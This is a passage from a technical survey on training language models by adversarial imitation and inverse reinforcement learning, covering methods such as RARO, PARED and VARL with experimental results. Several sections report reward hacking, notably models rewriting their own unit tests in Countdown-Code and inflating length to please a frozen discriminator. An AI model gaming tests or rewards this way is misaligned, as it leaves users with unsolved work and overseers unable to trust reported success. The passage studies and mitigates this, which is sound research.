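On four multiple-choice benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 64.9% after SFT, 64.8% after three rounds of SPIN and 66.7% after three rounds of the modified method. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the modified method's gain over SFT was smaller, at 0.7 points. Li and colleagues measured success by these scores, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show whether the models' text became more like the demonstrations.

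### When demonstrations leave out the reasoning

The methods so far assume that the demonstrator wrote the full response. But many demonstrations contain only an answer, while current models usually write a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) addresses this case with *relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization* (RARO).

Let $q$ be a question, $a$ an answer and $z$ the reasoning that comes before it. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is

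$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid q)\,\pi(a \mid q, z)$$

Suppose the model could write only two chains of reasoning. It writes the first 20% of the time and then gives the expert's answer with probability 0.9. It writes the second 80% of the time and then gives that answer with probability 0.1. The answer's total probability is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. To maximise the likelihood of the expert's answers, SFT would need this sum over all possible chains. With 2,048 tokens of reasoning and a vocabulary of 128,000, the sum has more than $10^{10{,}000}$ terms.

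RARO instead looks for a reward $r_\phi(a,q)$, with parameters $\phi$, such that training on it makes the expert's answers likely. The reward depends on the answer but not on the reasoning. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a,z \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a,z \mid q)\,e^{r_\phi(a,q)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(q)}$$

The exponential is the same for every chain of reasoning that leads to $a$, so summing over $z$ leaves it unchanged. The log-probability of an answer is then

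$$\log\pi^*(a \mid q) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q) + \frac{r_\phi(a,q)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(q)$$

The intractable sum is still there, inside the first term. But the reference policy doesn't depend on $\phi$, so that term disappears from the gradient. The gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is an average over the policy's own answers, which gives

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\right]\Big)$$

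Both averages can be estimated from samples alone. To sample from the second, the algorithm has the model reason and then answer, and discards the reasoning. The expert's average minus the policy's is again the maximum-entropy gradient. In practice, the current policy replaces $\pi^*$, so the gradient is exact only if reinforcement learning has fully optimized the policy for the current reward.

### A critic that compares answers

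Cai and colleagues use a language model, the *critic*, to compute the reward. In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer, reasons about it and labels it as the expert's or the policy's. The reward is the probability that it chooses the label "expert". They show that, with this reward, following the gradient above amounts to giving the critic a reward of 1 for each correct label, so GRPO can train both the critic and the policy.

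As the policy improves, this critic has more trouble telling the policy's answers from the demonstrated ones. Once they match, it can only guess, and the policy's reward becomes noise. RARO therefore shows the critic both answers to the same question and lets it declare a tie. The table gives the rewards for the two mathematical tasks below.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
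|---|---|---|
| Identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is less than 55% sure of its choice gets a higher average reward by declaring a tie. The policy then gets a fixed reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. The derivation covers only a critic that sees a single answer, so only experiments support using ties and pairs.

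One model serves as both policy and critic and trains on a mixture of the two tasks. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a *replay buffer* of the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the policy can return to an old trick once the critic can no longer detect it. Ma and colleagues keep past responses for a similar reason in GAD, where the reward changes with every update, and report gains of one to two percentage points.

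### Results on puzzles, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, starting from Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained to reason at length. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the example solutions. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote prompts to fit them. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

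| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Wins against published poems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT on answers with added reasoning | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the expert answer's probability | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

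RARO came close to matching training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking a solution takes a few lines of arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking can mean solving the problem again, it achieved about 60% of the gain from training with a verifier. RARO's Countdown accuracy rose with its reasoning budget, from 33.1% at 256 tokens to 61.3% at 4,096. SFT stayed at 40.7% throughout because it had learned to answer directly.

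The DeepMath critic had more help than the phrase "without a verifier" implies, because the demonstrations were the correct final answers. The critic always saw the correct answer, though it wasn't told which of the two answers that was. If the two agree, it can call a tie, so it has to work out the mathematics only when they differ. Poetry is a better test of how RARO does on tasks that can't be checked automatically. RARO's poems won four times as often as SFT's, but a model whose poems matched the published ones would win about half the time. RARO's rewards also oscillated during training.

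The critic was still useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic must have learned something about correctness, because a discriminator that only detected the difference between expert and policy would not be expected to choose well between two of the policy's own answers.

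Removing parts of the method from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath gave these results:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of sharing one model is uncertain. The larger drops came with visible failures. Without reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without the replay buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic declared only ties. In the full method, the critic declared a tie in about 70% of cases, far more often than the model solved test problems, so many ties probably involved wrong answers.

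RARO's training steps took 15% to 32% longer than steps with a verifier, and Cai and colleagues report that RARO also needed more steps.

Training against a discriminator doesn't always make a model's answers more correct. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on human bug fixes with a discriminator's score as the only reward. The model learned to make small edits, as the human programmers had, but it fixed no more bugs than before. The discriminator scored one program at a time, without writing out any reasoning. RARO lost most of its advantage over SFT under these two conditions.

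## Length, style and correctness: what a discriminator rewards

A discriminator is trained only to separate demonstrations from the policy's samples, so it can do well by recognising small edits without recognising whether they fix the bug. Its ideal score is the log density ratio between the two, so the properties whose frequencies differ most affect the score most, whether or not anyone cares about them.

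Suppose 90% of demonstrations contain a bulleted list and 60% are correct, while 10% of the policy's responses contain a list and 50% are correct. If the two properties are independent, adding a list raises a response's log-odds of being a demonstration by 4.39, about eleven times the 0.41 gained by correcting a wrong answer. A real discriminator may exaggerate this difference, because a list is easy to spot and an error may take several steps of work to find. A retrained discriminator stops rewarding lists once the policy uses them as often as the demonstrator does, but a frozen one continues to reward them.

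*Limitation Learning* (2025) applied GAIL to dialogue and examined the replies with extreme scores. The highest rewards went to a word followed by a question mark, and the lowest to question marks alone. A few random token sequences also received high rewards. Reward models trained on people's preferences have similar weaknesses. Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as its most common form.

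### PARED: a reward from eight named features

Restricting the discriminator's inputs is one way to limit shortcuts. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are a separate language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five are the proportions of automatically identified topics, and the last is length in units of 2,048 tokens. The method is called PARED, for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations.

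The discriminator is a logistic regression:

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot P(x,y) + b)}}, \qquad r(x,y) = \log D(x,y)$$

$P$ contains the eight features, their squares and the product of every pair, 44 numbers in all. Readers can see from the weights $w$ what the reward favours. If the averages of these 44 numbers are the same for demonstrations and policy samples, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every response. The method is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and it can't detect a difference that leaves all 44 averages unchanged.

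Training follows these steps:

1. Fit the discriminator to the demonstrations and to responses from the starting model.
2. Have the policy write four responses to each prompt.
3. Refit the discriminator. Half the weight goes to the original data, and half to the policy's responses from the last 30 steps and the matching demonstrations.
4. Score the new responses, update the policy by GRPO with a small KL penalty, and return to step 2.

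In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, so the policy imitated another model rather than people. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy served both, with a label in the prompt to indicate the audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, judging every pair in both orders. The win rates below exclude pairs where its verdict depended on the order. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator.

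| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED improved the SFT model, while direct reward made it worse. Wiliński and colleagues take this as support for learning how the features characterise demonstrations instead of just maximising the two scores. But on Gemma, direct reward beat PARED by 14 points, which is evidence against their interpretation.

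### A length shortcut in a frozen reward

The *AUC* is a common measure of how well a discriminator separates two sets. It is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen policy response. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance. Below 0.5, the policy's responses tend to outscore the demonstrations.

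A high AUC doesn't show that the score measures quality. In a separate test, PARED's discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's responses with an AUC of 0.875. The AUC was only 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the demonstrator's instructions and one with neutral instructions. Differences between the two models therefore probably accounted for much of the original separation. The highest-scoring of 16 GPT-OSS-20B responses had a win rate of only 58.2% against another response picked at random.

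Wiliński and colleagues tested whether refitting matters by training the Qwen SFT model against a discriminator that they froze after the first fit. Mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC on held-out data fell to 0.076, which means the discriminator scored the policy's response as more like a demonstration than the actual demonstration in about 92% of pairs.

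For adults, the discriminator gave length a weight of 2.57 and squared length a weight of 2.75. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the sum of these two terms by 2.36, which multiplies the discriminator's odds of "demonstration" by more than ten, before counting length's interactions with other features. The discriminator was fitted to much shorter responses, but its formula extends to any length, and nothing in it makes the reward fall again when a response becomes too long. The KL penalty didn't prevent the growth either. Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator also led to excessive length, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

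With refitting, mean length rose only to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54. The table shows win rates against the original Qwen model, with and without length as a feature.

| Features and starting model | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| With length, from the original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length, from the SFT model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, from the original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
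| Without length, from the SFT model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting made a large difference only when length was among the discriminator's features and training began from the SFT model. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, even with a frozen discriminator. But if the designer wants the policy to imitate the demonstrator's length, removing the feature also removes the direct incentive to match it. Length didn't grow much in the frozen run from the original model, so a length feature doesn't always lead to this failure.

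A discriminator refitted only on the latest responses can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues found that the accuracy of GAD's discriminator fell below chance six times during training, but only once when half of each batch came from earlier responses.

### Higher win rates without a closer match

If PARED worked by imitation, its responses should have moved closer to the demonstrations as the win rate rose. Wiliński and colleagues measured this distance with the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the similarity of responses within each set to their similarity across the two sets. They computed it from the eight features, and it is zero when those features have the same joint distribution in both sets.

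The distance fell from 0.065 to 0.020 when PARED training started from the original Qwen model, but rose in all three experiments that started from SFT models. The table gives the distances at the start and at or near the end of training.

| Model and prompts | Win rate after SFT | Win rate after PARED | Distance at start | Distance at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, main experiment | 79.0% | 85.8% | 0.0075 | 0.0236 |
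| Gemma, main experiment | 50.1% | 61.8% | 0.0047 | 0.0079 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback prompts | 56.1% | 66.6% | 0.0073 | 0.0112 |

The gains after SFT therefore didn't come from matching the demonstrations more closely on these features. In the first experiment, the distance tripled while the discriminator's AUC stayed close to 0.5, so near-chance performance isn't evidence of a match.

Part of the cause may be the old responses in the refit, which make the reward steadier but also change its target. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score compares the demonstrator with whatever mixture of old and new responses the discriminator trains on. In PARED, half of that mixture always comes from the starting model. Suppose that in the two-token example the starting model is uniform and the policy already matches the demonstrator. The ideal discriminator would still give aa log-odds of 0.25 and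 ba log-odds of −0.56, so training would push the policy past the match.

Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may also reflect the judge's preference for a certain style or length. The helpfulness and harmlessness features overlap with what Gemini was asked to assess, and language models used as judges often favour longer answers.

### VARL: a verifier and a discriminator together

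When an automatic check is available, the discriminator doesn't have to judge correctness. Damani and colleagues combine the check with a discriminator in *Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, or VARL. A response that passes the check gets a reward of $D$, the discriminator's probability that it came from the demonstrator, and a response that fails gets 0. The discriminator trains only on responses that pass, so it can't succeed merely by detecting errors that the check already catches.

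Let $\alpha$ be the policy's pass rate, $\rho(z)$ the distribution of some features $z$ in the demonstrations, and $q(z)$ their distribution in the policy's passing responses. The ideal discriminator outputs $\rho/(\rho+q)$, so the expected reward is

$$\alpha\sum_z q(z)\,\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+q(z)} = \alpha\left(\frac12 - \frac14\sum_z\frac{(\rho(z)-q(z))^2}{\rho(z)+q(z)}\right)$$

The sum on the right is the *Vincze–Le Cam divergence*, another f-divergence. It is 0 when the distributions match perfectly and 2 when they don't overlap. A policy that matches perfectly earns half its pass rate, and one with no overlap earns nothing.

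The discriminator's output $D$ works better than other discriminator rewards when multiplied by a correctness score, because it always lies between 0 and 1. The log-odds can be negative, and PARED's $\log D$ always is, so a correct response could earn less than a failed one, which gets zero. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ is positive but has no upper limit, which can make updates noisy.

Damani and colleagues describe the product as putting correctness first, which is true of a single response because a failed one earns nothing however human it looks. On average, though, a policy that fails more often can earn more if it matches human responses more closely. A policy that passes 90% of the time with a divergence of 1 earns 0.225, while one that passes 60% of the time and matches perfectly earns 0.30. The product removes the need to choose a weight for each goal, but it still trades one off against the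 other.

### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a human fix and unit tests. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the tests alone was about as accurate, but it learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL's edits were close in size to the human ones.

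For stories, the demonstrations were 25,000 popular responses to writing prompts on Reddit. No program can verify a story, so a language model judge served as the verifier, and a story passed if the judge preferred it to the human one. A different judge, GPT-5.5, evaluated the results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone scored slightly higher, but more than half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of the stories from judge-only training were overwritten, compared with almost none under every other method.

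The story discriminator was given summaries of the stories, which another language model wrote under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style, and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's story length then swung widely during training, and its verifier reward was lower. When a discriminator relies on length, retraining it can thus make the policy's output length oscillate, because the policy changes its length, the discriminator learns to penalise the new length, and the policy changes it again.

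A summary removes many such cues, but it also limits what the policy can learn. Two stories with the same summary get the same score, so training doesn't reward the policy for matching human sentence rhythm unless the summary includes it. The designer has to choose the features, and therefore which differences affect the score, before knowing which shortcuts the policy will learn.

### A task with a flawed verifier

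The third experiment used Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it. The training reward depends on whether the solution passes the returned test, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. Damani and colleagues also ran each solution against the original test to measure hacking. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, and 10% of them contained a hack.

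When trained with reinforcement learning on the flawed reward, the model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the tests instead. The hacking rate stayed above 96% with no KL penalty and with penalties of $\beta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.01$. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as with a reward that couldn't be hacked.

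Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty failed because a hacked response can share many tokens and local patterns with ordinary ones. The penalty is also small compared with the reward. Suppose the SFT model hacks 1% of the time. A policy that always hacks, but keeps the relative probabilities of the hacked responses the same, has a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, from the SFT model. At $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is only about 0.05, while hacking guarantees a reward of 1. A much larger penalty would discourage hacking, but it would also limit the model's progress on the puzzles.

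The discriminator's score for a hack depends on how common hacks are in the policy's responses compared with the demonstrations. If hacks made up 96% of the policy's passing responses and 10% of the demonstrations, the ideal discriminator would score a hack 0.09 and an honest solution 0.96. In training, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to near zero, which is consistent with this account.

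The account doesn't explain why hacking fell as low as 1%, since exact matching would have left hacks in about 10% of passing responses. At 1%, hacks would be rarer than in the demonstrations, so the ideal discriminator would score them 0.91, compared with 0.48 for honest solutions. Perhaps the policy hacked too rarely to earn this higher reward often, or perhaps the real discriminator penalised edited tests more than the ideal one would. In either case, the success depended on demonstrations that were mostly honest.

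Damani and colleagues multiplied the two scores. When they added the scores instead, a hack still received the verifier's full point after the discriminator had detected it, and results on the puzzles were much worse. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

### Does the critic have to reason?

Without the verifier, VARL's discriminator barely improved accuracy on bug fixes or the puzzles, but RARO's critic succeeded on a similar number puzzle. An obvious explanation is that only RARO's critic reasons before giving a verdict.

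Learning correctness would have helped the bug-fix discriminator tell human fixes from the policy's, because the human fixes were correct and many of the policy's were not. An ideal discriminator would have given every faulty program a score of zero and so acted as a verifier. Damani and colleagues suggest that the actual discriminator failed to do this because demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but correctness only implicitly. To detect a fault, the discriminator would have had to infer what the program does.

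RARO's results on number puzzles support the reasoning explanation. A puzzle usually has several solutions, so comparing an answer with the expert's isn't enough to tell whether it's right. After training, Cai and colleagues used the critic to choose among the policy's answers without showing it an expert answer, and accuracy rose from 54.4% to 75.0%. The critic must have been able to check at least some of the arithmetic.

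RARO was less accurate on DeepMath when its critic didn't reason, but this result is harder to interpret. That critic labelled every comparison a tie, so it gave no useful reward, whereas VARL's discriminator gave informative rewards for the wrong property. A critic without the option of a tie might have learned something even without reasoning.

Reasoning also wasn't enough by itself, since RARO barely beat SFT when its critic was given only one answer at a time. Written reasoning isn't always necessary either. The implicit reward model in Razin and colleagues' route puzzle recognised correct routes without it. Its training pairs contrasted correct routes with incorrect ones, so it had no easier difference to learn.

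The form of the answers may therefore matter as much as the critic's ability to reason. A DeepMath answer is often a number or short formula with little style to detect, and the critic always sees the correct one during training, whereas a bug fix is a whole program, and a critic can detect the size of the edit without understanding the code. The two sets of experiments also used different models, data and starting points, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A direct test would train critics on the same bug fixes, with and without written reasoning, and with and without showing them the human fix alongside the model's.

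## Estimation, instability and cost with long responses

The critics in those experiments took inputs ranging from a single number to a whole program. Length causes problems even for an ideal critic, because small differences between two policies add up across tokens. The log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, and this sum determines both an ideal discriminator's scores and the importance weights used to learn from another policy's samples.

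### Importance weights collapse with length

Guided cost learning used importance weights to estimate the partition function. Language-model training also uses them to correct for *stale* responses, which an earlier version of the model wrote. Each response gets a weight $w$, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure how many of $B$ responses still count by the *effective sample size*:

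$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This equals $B$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single response has nearly all the weight.

Suppose the token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical token is about 5% more or less likely under one policy than under the other. The logarithm of the weight is the sum of these log-ratios, so over $T$ tokens it is roughly normal with variance $0.05^2\,T$. In a large sample, the usable share, $\mathrm{ESS}/B$, is then about $e^{-0.05^2 T}$.

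| Tokens | Usable share | Responses needed to equal 100 fresh ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 128 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1,218 |
| 4,000 | 0.005% | 2.2 million |

Positive correlation between tokens would make the share fall faster.

Huang and colleagues saw this while training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with responses generated up to ten updates earlier. The effective sample size collapsed first. The policy then moved abruptly away from the one that generated the responses, and accuracy dropped sharply. They had capped each weight at 8, which delayed the collapse longer than the other caps and filters they tried but didn't prevent it.

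One common remedy replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPO* that this introduces a length-dependent bias. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the true weight is 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) instead weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that point. This keeps the correction exact and leaves out the noise from later tokens, but in the example above the usable share at the 2,000th token would still be 0.7%.

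Shen and colleagues keep the product but shrink large weights smoothly. With their settings for above-average responses, a weight of 2 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 10 becomes nearly zero. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 70.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it only tied with the best. They also show that reshaping the weights is equivalent to averaging over a distribution other than the current policy's. This may be acceptable when the goal is a higher reward, but it biases any estimate of how closely two distributions match.

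*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with importance weights to mathematics and coding. Each response's weight is $e^{R(\tau)}/\pi(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is its return under the learned reward and $\pi(\tau)$ is its probability under the policy. If two responses have equal returns and the policy's log-probability averages −0.1 per token, a 600-token response has about 22,000 times the weight of a 500-token one. Wu and colleagues calculate the weights as logarithms and normalise them within each batch, which prevents numerical overflow but doesn't stop one response from dominating.

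They also found adversarial training unstable in early experiments. To stabilise it, they treated the policy's correct answers as extra demonstrations and used only its failures as negative examples. The learned reward therefore depends on an answer check as well as on the demonstrations. In the main experiments, the policy's reward combined the check with the learned reward, which had at most a tenth of the check's weight. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average mathematics accuracy to 41.6%, compared with 38.4% for reinforcement learning on the check alone. Behaviour cloning lowered it from 30.5% to 25.7%. The gain is evidence that a learned reward can usefully supplement a check, but it doesn't show that the method estimated the demonstrator's distribution accurately.

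### Discriminators become too accurate

Suppose the demonstrator and the policy differ by only 0.01 nats of KL divergence per token. If the log-ratios are again roughly normal, an ideal discriminator that sees one 100-token response from each correctly identifies the demonstrator's 84% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, the total divergence is 10 nats and the discriminator is right 99.9% of the time.

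A discriminator this accurate gives the policy little guidance. The policy's typical response has log-odds of about −10, so the discriminator assigns it a 0.00005 probability of being a demonstration. A much better response, with log-odds of −8, gets 0.0003. If the reward is this probability, both responses get a reward close to zero.

Using the log-odds as the reward preserves the difference in principle, but the discriminator has to learn them from data. Once it scores a demonstration far above the policy's response, its loss is almost zero, and further training on that pair barely changes the scores. The discriminator then gets little training signal about which of the policy's responses is better. SFT avoids this problem because it trains directly on each demonstrated token.

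GAD's warm-up reduces this problem by first bringing the student closer to the teacher, though Chen and colleagues point out that a discriminator that is too weak also gives poor feedback. In one GAD run by Ma and colleagues, the discriminator averaged about 89% accuracy on new pairs. Under the same normal approximation, an ideal discriminator would reach this accuracy with a difference of only about 1.6 nats per response. A real discriminator can miss much of the difference. This keeps its reward usable, but the policy then has no incentive to correct what the discriminator misses.

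### One demonstration per prompt

Many datasets contain only one demonstration per prompt, and a single demonstration gives very little information about the distribution it came from. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained GAD with one teacher response per prompt.

One demonstrator might toss a coin on every prompt to choose between answering aa and bb. Another might always give the same answer to the same prompt, but with the choice varying unpredictably from prompt to prompt. With one response per prompt, their data look the same. More prompts don't help distinguish them unless we assume that similar prompts have similar response distributions. In practice, this assumption comes from the way the neural network generalises.

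A few more demonstrations per prompt help only a little. Wu and colleagues collected four for each problem from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but even four responses from the two-token demonstrator would have a 66% chance of containing no "ba".

The scarcity of demonstrations also affects the discriminator. It receives the same demonstration every time a prompt is repeated, so it could memorise the demonstrations and reject everything else, including good responses that the demonstrator might have written. Energy-based fine-tuning has no discriminator, but it too usually has only one completion per prompt to match.

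### A reward that moves with the policy

An adversarial reward also changes whenever the policy does. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the current student gives it 20% of the time. An ideal discriminator trained on fresh student responses scores A above B by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.77$$

Suppose earlier students gave A and B equally often, and half the student responses in each training batch come from them. The student side of the batch then contains 35% A and 65% B, which lowers the gap to

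$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} = 2.01$$

The reward depends less on the latest student, so it reacts less to a sudden change in the student's behaviour. In this example, though, the smaller gap would make no difference to GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so with only two possible scores, the advantages are the same for any positive gap. Old responses matter when there are more than two kinds of response and the mixture changes some gaps more than others.

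As with PARED, old responses can push the policy past the point where it matches its target. If the student here already matched the teacher, the same pool would give a gap of 0.77 instead of zero. This error fades if the student stops changing, because the pool covers only about 16 training steps. PARED's discriminator, by contrast, keeps training on responses from the starting model.

Ma and colleagues tested the pool with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the same amount of discriminator training as ordinary GAD. Three language models judged the answers on four sets of prompts. The gain of one to two percentage points held for both students and all three judges. All 24 individual comparisons favoured the pool, though they aren't independent because they share prompts and student responses.

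Discriminator accuracy fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it, but these counts come from a single run of 748 updates. The lowest accuracy was 41% without the pool and 46% with it. These results suggest that the pool makes training steadier, but each discriminator faced a different student, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pool's effect on the discriminator.

The results with RARO's replay buffer and SODA's fixed responses also suggest that keeping old responses helps, although Chen and colleagues attribute SODA's advantage to a clearer contrast with the teacher.

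### The cost of fresh responses

SFT needs only the demonstrations, whereas adversarial training needs new responses from the policy throughout. In GAD, the student generates eight responses per prompt in each of two adversarial passes over 200,000 prompts, or about 3.2 million responses of up to 1,536 tokens each. SODA samples one response per prompt and does this only once.

The table lists published training times, including those given earlier for GAD and energy-based fine-tuning. Each row compares two methods, but the models, data and hardware differ between rows.

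| Method | Time | Alternative | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, 7 billion parameters | about 40 hours | SODA (brief SFT, then DPO) | about 4 hours |
| Energy-based fine-tuning, one pass over the programming data | about 36 hours | SFT | half an hour |
| rePIRL, 3 billion parameters | 13.3 hours | Reinforcement learning with an answer check | 9 hours |

GAD also needs more memory than SODA, partly because it has to hold a discriminator about as large as the student.

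Both methods in the last row generate fresh responses, so the difference of roughly 50% comes from learning a reward. RARO's overhead per step was smaller still. Learning the reward therefore adds much less overhead than moving from SFT to any kind of on-policy training.

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) reports that generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. One batch of 32,000-token responses from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, during which the processors reserved for training are idle. Many systems avoid the wait by generating and training at the same time, but the responses then come from older versions of the model, which brings back the problem with importance weights.

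Huang and colleagues reduce the damage by lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the usable share. If the share falls from 100% to 8%, the learning rate falls to 29% of its normal value. They also subtract from the reward a baseline chosen to minimise noise in the update. On a mathematics task in which the model used tools over several turns, training on responses up to two updates old matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105. A run that only capped the weights collapsed.

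### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that uses tools writes only part of its trajectory. *PACT* (2026) describes each turn as reasoning, a tool call and the environment's reply. The model produces the reasoning and the call, and the reply serves only as context for the next turn. Ordinary text generation has no such replies, so Li and colleagues could treat it as a one-step problem in their analysis of self-play.

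The environment's replies can vary even when the agent takes the same actions. As with supervised fine-tuning, the environment's probabilities cancel when we compare two policies' probabilities for a whole trajectory, so an ideal trajectory discriminator is unaffected by luck. If the demonstrator usually searches well, though, a trained discriminator may learn to associate good search results with the demonstrator. It may then reward an agent whose poor query happened to return good results, even though the results add no evidence about which policy produced the trajectory once the query is known. Tilting whole trajectories by their return also favours lucky outcomes, and using causal entropy avoids this error.

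Demonstrations are expensive to collect for such tasks. In *From History to State* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, rose from 16% after SFT on 25 expert trajectories to 57% after SFT on 1,000. Using all 1,571 gave similar performance. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that an agent that only imitates never sees what happens after an action the expert didn't take, so it doesn't learn to recover from its mistakes. This could contribute to the plateau on WebShop.

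Practice provides that information, but many environments give a reward only at the end, if at all. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that longer interactions make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit.

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to provide feedback at every turn. The method, InversePRM, learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that scores each action by the return expected to follow it. As in IQ-Learn, the difference $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$ acts as the reward for one turn. A classification loss trains this difference to be high on the demonstrator's turns and low on turns from all earlier versions of the agent. The agent then learns to choose actions with a high $Q$, subject to a KL penalty for moving away from its previous version.

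Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 30 actions to complete a household task such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The demonstrator was a trained 8-billion-parameter model that succeeded 91.0% of the time. The table compares agents with 3 billion parameters. The agent in the last row learned from success or failure at the end of each game instead of from the demonstrations.

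| Training | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the demonstrations | – | 63.4% | – |
| InversePRM | 64.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| Outcome rewards | 64.9% | 73.9% | 85.8% |

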